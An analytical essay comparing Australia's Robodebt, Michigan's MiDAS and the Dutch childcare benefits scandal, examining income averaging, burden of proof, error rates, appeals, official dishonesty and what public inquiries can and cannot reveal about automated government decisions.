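The Robodebt royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved development of the proposal. The investigators did not refer the two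 officials for prosecution because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan launched MiDAS in October 2013. Claimants who sued over it in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* described a process much like Robodebt's. The software looked for conflicts between a person's claims and an employer's wage reports, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the overpayment.

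MiDAS also averaged income, over a quarter of a year. If a woman earned US$7,800 in six weeks and then lost her job, her average over the 13 weeks was US$600 a week, so she would appear to have worked through the seven weeks she was unemployed.

Of the three cases, only Michigan's has an official error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the first findings the state reviewed were wrong. People still quote that figure, including the unemployment agency's director, Dale (2023), but the final review covered many more cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for cases in which nobody had appealed:

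| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the state reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70%. Most of the people whose findings were reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. So 70% is the error rate for accusations of fraud, and the error rate for overpayments was presumably much lower.

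The computer may have sent investigators a different mix of cases, so the difference between 85% and 44% does not necessarily show that human review worked better. Investigators also used the same bad arithmetic. When the state had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals, or about a third of the staff-handled cases reviewed, to quarterly averaging. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the state reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many did not. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming, but the state could no longer show that they had.

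Few people appealed, and appeals resolved 4,955 cases from this period, about 7% of the total. The findings in the other 93% would have stood without the mass review. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped using the computer alone to decide fraud cases. Reviewing the old findings took another two years. The state owed more than US$20.8 million in refunds, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle a class action. It also began replacing MiDAS, at a cost of US$78 million.

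### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case involved machine learning, but its harshest rule came from an interpretation of the law. The tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years, parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share had to repay the entire allowance.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance is €10,000, and a mother can document only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under this "all-or-nothing" rule, she must repay the full €10,000. If the authority had reduced the allowance in proportion to her documented costs, she would owe about €417.

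From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose applications for staff to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and gave staff no reason for a high score. The Dutch data protection regulator found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the authority €2.75 million. Officials selected some victims without the model. In one of the best-known cases, they stopped payments to roughly 300 families because they suspected the families' childcare agency of fraud.

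In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, concluded that it had treated those families wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority that August. Appeals gave parents little protection, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

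A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), held the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts all partly responsible, and the government resigned in January 2021. Victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation. These numbers can't be used to calculate the model's error rate because they include parents whom officials had selected in other ways.

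### Proof, appeals, testing and the power to stop

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who had to prove the facts | The recipient, sometimes five years later | The claimant, within ten days | The parent, for the whole contribution |
| Did appeals expose the common fault? | Yes, but in private decisions | Few people appealed | The highest court upheld the rule until 2019 |
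| Accuracy measured before launch | A pilot, not properly evaluated | No published test | No published test |
| Who could stop it | Ministers and the department, or a court | The state agency, or a court | Ministers and the tax authority, or the highest court |
| Public challenge to shutdown | About 35 months | About 4 months | About 26 months |

The periods in the last row start with the first reports of wrong debts in December 2016 for Robodebt and with the federal lawsuit for MiDAS. For the Dutch case, the period runs from the Ombudsman's report to the end of the all-or-nothing rule. Internal warnings came earlier. Robodebt continued for about five years after the 2014 legal advice, and the all-or-nothing rule continued for 31 months after Palmen's memo. Michigan had no inquiry with a royal commission's powers, so any early warnings there may still be undisclosed. A government can look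 slower than another because it was investigated more thoroughly.

All three governments put the burden of proof on people who were badly placed to meet it. Australia's department had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months, then asked about income from years before. Some employers had closed. If a recipient didn't reply, the software kept the averaged figure, even though many recipients had moved house or no longer checked their benefits account and may not have seen the request. Keeping that figure was much cheaper for the department than finding out why someone hadn't replied.

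Appeals worked badly in the Netherlands and Australia for different reasons. The Dutch court accepted the faulty rule, so better access to appeals would not have helped much before 2019. Australia's tribunal rejected the averaging rule, but the department could confine each decision to one person. In 2019 it tried to do the same when Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court, recalculating her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained the court's declaration that November. Robodebt's tribunal did find the fault in the system's design, contrary to what the delegation argument predicts, and the failure came afterwards.

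The people who could most easily have stopped each system also had reasons to keep it. Robodebt's supporters had promised large savings, and the department measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. In 2014, Tenille Collins, a department official, expressed reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A proper test could have shown that much of the promised savings did not exist.

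### How much automation was to blame

Replacing the software with people while keeping the same rules would not have fixed any of these systems. Australia's averaging would have been just as wrong if done by hand. In 2015 staff handled the cases in a manual version of the scheme, which also used the tax data to raise debts when recipients did not respond. Michigan's investigators made the same mistake as its software. The Dutch rule came from officials and judges, and a family selected by a person faced the same demand as one flagged by the model.

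But automation did make Robodebt much larger. The department went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending that many notices every week. At the old pace, staff would have reviewed fewer than 90,000 files in the scheme's lifetime. Even if every review had produced an invalid debt, that would have been only about a fifth of the 433,000 people affected. The old process also required an officer to look at the file and contact the recipient, so the officer had a chance to learn that Maria had lost her job in December.

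Dishonesty was a separate cause. Officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and misled the Ombudsman, and they could have done both even if clerks had run the whole scheme. Better testing would not necessarily have stopped them, since the department already had the pilot results and the legal advice. This is strong evidence that measuring a system's behaviour is not enough to control it. In Michigan, by contrast, the mass review led to tens of thousands of reversals, but only after the agency had stopped the automatic decisions and new leaders had taken charge.

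The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address these separate causes. It recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the tribunal publish significant first-level decisions. It also proposed a legal duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The recommendation for that body mentions no power to suspend a system. Without that power, an auditor could have reported the averaging error in 2017 and ministers could still have defended it for two more years, as they did after Carney reported it.

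### What inquiries reveal and what they miss

Inquiries are very good at establishing who knew what, and when. An audit of Robodebt's outputs could have found false debts, but not that a paragraph was missing from the Cabinet proposal. To find the omission, investigators had to compare drafts, emails and legal advice, and then question the people who wrote them. Testimony also corrected official explanations, including the claim that the department had changed the process to satisfy its lawyers, which might otherwise have been accepted.

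Compelling officials to answer an investigator's questions can make prosecution harder, because they usually get some protection against having their answers used to convict them. The public learned more about what happened from the anti-corruption commission's investigation, but the commission could not use important admissions from it in a criminal case. Inquiries are also slow. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, more than three years after Robodebt ended and almost nine years after the first legal advice.

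The main weakness of these inquiries as evidence about automated systems in general is that governments hold them only after something has gone badly wrong. Ignored advice played a part in at least two of these three failures, but that doesn't show how often ignoring advice leads to disaster. Suppose a country has 1,000 automated systems, ten of which become scandals, and officials ignored a warning about each of the ten. If they also ignored warnings about 200 of the other 990, only about 5% of the systems with ignored warnings became scandals. An inquiry into the ten would not find the other 200. Some of those 200 warnings may have been mistaken, and some of the systems may still be harming people who have not found each other.

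We also learn little from inquiries about systems that somebody stopped in time. Outsiders know why Amsterdam shelved Smart Check mostly because the city opened its records to journalists. No parliament held hearings on why the city's staff acted on the results. A government that wanted to avoid another Robodebt could learn as much from Amsterdam's staff as from the Robodebt officials who ignored the evidence they had.
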